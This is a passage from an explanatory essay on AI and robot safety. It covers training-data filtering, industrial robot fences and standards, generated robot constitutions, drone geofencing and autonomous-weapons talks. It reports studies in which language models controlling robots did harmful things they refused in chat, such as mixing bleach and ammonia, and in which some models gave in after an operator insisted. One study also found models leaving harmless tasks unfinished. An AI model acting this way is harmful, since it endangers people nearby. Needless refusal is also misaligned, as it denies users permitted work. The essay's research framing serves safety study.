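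The most promising safeguard for open-weight models is to keep dangerous knowledge out of them from the start. In 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of several fairly small models. The models performed as well as usual on unrelated tasks. They also resisted learning the removed knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long.

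This result shows that some technical safeguards on a downloadable model can survive a determined user. The main weakness is that the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can remove papers about particular pathogens from the training data with little effect on the model's other abilities, but the ability to find flaws in software is hard to separate from the ability to write good software.

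Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical. He considers safeguards modestly effective on models that companies run themselves, but notes that open models without these safeguards are already powerful enough for many malicious purposes. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he would focus on limiting the damage from misuse.

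The most capable models were all closed when Rescorla wrote in July 2026. The best Chinese models, many of them open-weight, had typically been six months to a year behind, although some recent ones were competitive on certain tasks. If that gap persists, restricting the models that are best at hacking gives defenders up to about a year before anyone can download a similar one.

Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2024 that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a substantial risk of sexual images made without consent. Their judgement about software was reasonable then but now looks out of date. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted about 2,500 serious software flaws that major organisations disclosed in July 2026. That was around five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its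 restricted hacking models.

The timing suggests that defenders were using AI to find flaws before attackers did, though the count doesn't measure how many of the discoveries came from AI. Attackers also learn where to look when a flaw is disclosed, and some owners are slow to install the fix, as NotPetya showed.

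## Robots, drones and physical harm

Factories have used powerful robots since the 1960s without giving them values of any kind, and engineers made them fairly safe mostly by keeping people out of their way. Alignment might still seem most urgent for machines with bodies, because nobody can undo a fatal injury, whereas companies can often restore their files after an attack like NotPetya.

### Fences, speed limits and emergency stops

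A traditional industrial robot repeats its programmed movements whether or not someone is standing in the way. Engineers therefore put it behind a fence, with a gate that stops the robot when opened, and fit emergency stop buttons nearby. A worker who has to program the robot from inside the fence runs it at no more than 25 centimetres a second and holds a switch that stops the robot if they let go or clench their hand in panic.

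A curtain of light beams can replace part of the fence. The robot has to stop before someone who crosses the beams can reach it, so the curtain must stand at least *S* = *KT* + *C* from the danger. *K* is the speed of a person walking in, usually taken as 1.6 metres a second, *T* is the time the system needs to stop, and *C* is an allowance for an outstretched arm. If *T* is half a second, *KT* is 0.8 metres. The calculation doesn't depend on the purpose of the robot's program.

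The international standard for these protections is ISO 10218. Its 2025 revision was the first major one since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). ANSI, the American standards institute, lists changes including a test of the maximum force that some robots can exert, cybersecurity requirements, and rules for robots that share a workspace with people. According to The Robot Report, the standard's second part covers the whole installation and emphasises risk assessment. This matters because the danger a robot arm poses can depend on whether it holds, for example, a sponge or a blade.

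Factory robots still occasionally kill people. In the United States, 41 people died in accidents involving robots from 1992 to 2017, fewer than two a year. In 78% of cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, often during maintenance, when people have to go inside the robot's safety fence. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 severe accidents in American reports for 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots mainly severed fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet.

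South Korea recorded 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. The American reports cover only severe injuries, so the Korean figure doesn't show that Korean factories are more dangerous. None of these figures measure how many injuries the fences prevented, but the deaths during maintenance suggest that the fences give the least protection when people have to work inside them.

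### Why engineers did not use Asimov's laws

George Devol and Joseph Engelberger, who devised what is often considered the first industrial robot, were fascinated by Isaac Asimov's stories, according to *OUTPUT*, a paper on industrial robots in the arts. But Asimov used his Three Laws of Robotics to create plots in which they went wrong, not as an engineering method. In the story "Runaround", a robot ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place circles the fuel endlessly because its duty to obey exactly balances its duty to protect itself.

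When someone asked roboticists in 2009 why they didn't build Asimov's laws into their machines, they answered that the laws were in English and nobody could program that. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall this answer and point out that language models have removed the obstacle. A robot that runs on such a model can take written rules in its instructions.

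The rules themselves are still hard to specify. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a surgical robot that followed it literally would not operate. It also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction, so a kitchen robot could leave its work to look for accidents in the street. A fence is much easier to specify because it doesn't require a definition of harm.

### Constitutions written for robots

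Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for better rules by starting from specific dangers. They had one AI model suggest a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table, to add to a photograph of an ordinary room, and had a second model edit the picture. The first model then wrote instructions that would be dangerous in that scene, along with rules against following them. The researchers combined these rules into "constitutions" of various lengths.

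They tested the constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which compares the model's judgments with people's on whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. They also ran the test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, to see how much the written rules would protect people if the model had bad values. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people | Agreement after reversing good and bad |
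|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the model without rules, because it had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether the instruction broke a rule. Still, detailed rules seem to help most when the model's own values are bad. The best constitution was about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, so it would be slow for a robot to use and hard for a person to check.

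Adding exceptions didn't always help. Ten rounds of automatic amendments to Asimov's laws reduced their average score across the two tests from 75.1% to 67.7%. In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution objected to cutting a banana because it was fragile.

### What models do when they control a robot

The benchmark measures whether a model recognises a bad instruction, not whether it would refuse to carry one out. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate robot tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. HuggingChat approved ten harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one.

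Every chatbot that Azeem and colleagues tested accepted taking a mobility aid away from its user without permission. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected "sexual predation" by name but accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. The researchers ran each prompt only once under each condition and didn't use a robot, so the counts are rough. But they applied a rule from engineering, where one dangerous failure is enough to ground an aircraft until someone fixes the cause.

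Newer models are better at refusing harmful requests in conversation, but they don't reliably refuse them when controlling robots. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. Six models refused 72% of the requests in text. When they controlled a real two-armed robot by choosing positions for its grippers, they refused in only 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but didn't refuse in any of its robot trials.

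Some failures occurred because the models misidentified objects, such as describing a baby doll as a bag. But in simulation, telling the models what the objects were made no real difference. On the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the ammonia and bleach in 21 trials and tried to pour them together in 18. The study used only five tasks, each with one wording, so the percentages could change considerably with different tasks.

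*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found more mixed results on eleven tasks in which the instruction sounded innocent but the scene made it dangerous. In one task, someone asks a robot to clear a knife off a chopping board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% when the model advised an imaginary robot as a chatbot to 47% when it controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that pouring bleach into acid would release chlorine gas, poured the bleach, and mentioned the gas in its report afterwards.

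Among the closed models, Claude Fable 5.2 almost never followed a dangerous instruction when first asked while controlling the arm, but it gave in during 54 of 220 episodes after the operator insisted, usually offering only a reassurance. The two GPT models never gave in, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished.

Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of models can't fully explain their different results. Alt's models could look up what a container held and speak to the operator, which may have made refusing easier. Whatever the explanation, a model's good safety record in chat is poor evidence that it will behave safely in a robot.

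Many robots instead use models trained to turn images and instructions directly into movements. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) reports that ten families of such models acted unsafely on every harmful instruction, but its test counted almost any movement as unsafe, so a robot that backed away would also have failed. The result still suggests that these models rarely keep still when given a dangerous instruction.

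### Consumer drones at war

People use small drones to film weddings, inspect roofs and search for missing hikers. In Ukraine, both armies have used the same models, many of them made by the Chinese company DJI, to find targets and drop grenades. Soldiers also attach explosives to cheap racing-style drones and fly them into targets, watching through the onboard camera. United Nations monitors found that short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon.

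The use of DJI drones in the war in Ukraine is dual use in both the narrow and the broad sense. DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but volunteers and traders kept buying its drones elsewhere and sending them to the front. Soldiers also installed altered software that removed the built-in limits on where and how high the drones could fly.

One of those limits was geofencing, which uses satellite positioning to stop a drone from entering or taking off in a forbidden area. After a government employee accidentally crashed a DJI drone on the White House lawn in January 2015, the company released an update that blocked flights over central Washington. In January 2025, DJI replaced most of its forbidden zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. American law had never required the company to block flights. DJI said the change returned control to operators,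 who bear the final responsibility, which is close to the claim that misuse is a human problem.

A warning helps pilots who don't know they are near an airport, but it doesn't stop those who don't care. Days before DJI announced that it would end its geofencing, a man near Los Angeles lost sight of his drone, which hit a plane fighting wildfires and put the plane out of service. Geofences are most useful against careless people like him, because soldiers have the motive and the skill to remove them. DJI withdrew its geofencing while it still worked, which is unusual for a safeguard.

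### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also pledged to review customers' plans where possible and to explore technical features that would make the robots harder to arm. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

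The pledge had no means of enforcement and covered only the companies that signed it. Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign, had already let a partner display a rifle on one of its robot dogs in 2021. In 2024, Chinese soldiers training in Cambodia displayed an armed robot dog that looked like a Unitree model, although Unitree has said it doesn't sell to the Chinese military. If the robot was Unitree's and the company's statement is true, the robot was armed even though Unitree kept its promise. Boston Dynamics has since supported a proposed Massachusetts law against arming robots, which would also bind buyers and rival makers.

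### Talks on autonomous weapons

Most drones in Ukraine have a human pilot, and NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that not every drone is an autonomous weapon. The term usually means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Radio jamming has made such weapons more attractive, because a drone that can steer itself doesn't need a signal from its pilot.

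Countries have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for 13 years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. At its review conference in November 2026, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

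The members agreed instead that government experts would spend two years drafting an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

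Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look identical to one that doesn't. Intent alignment would not be enough, because a commander might order a massacre. The laws of war require soldiers to spare civilians and people who surrender, so a weapon acting alone would need something closer to value alignment to obey those laws.

### Whether physical limits replace alignment

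Physical limits make alignment less necessary when the danger comes from the robot's own movement. A fence protects a worker from a welding arm even if the arm's software is faulty, and a limit on the arm's force can protect someone working beside it.

These limits protect people much less when the danger comes from what the robot does with other objects. A slow, weak, padded arm could still put a can of compressed air on a burner or a knife in a toy box. Homes are full of such objects, and a household robot can't be useful if it is fenced off from them. It needs to recognise the danger and stop, so alignment becomes more necessary as robots leave the factory and take on more varied work.

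Good judgement can't replace the physical limits either. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) found that three leading models identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. But when models had to point to objects a robot could handle safely, given limits such as a maximum load, they broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. A robot aligned with human values could therefore still drop a heavy pan on someone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines a model that reasons about safety before acting with separate low-level systems that can prevent collisions.

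Robots are also harder to misuse on a large scale than software. Someone who wants a thousand armed robots has to buy or build each one and get it to its target, while a thousand copies of a program cost almost nothing. But the war in Ukraine shows that this barrier is weak for a government once the machines cost a few hundred dollars each.
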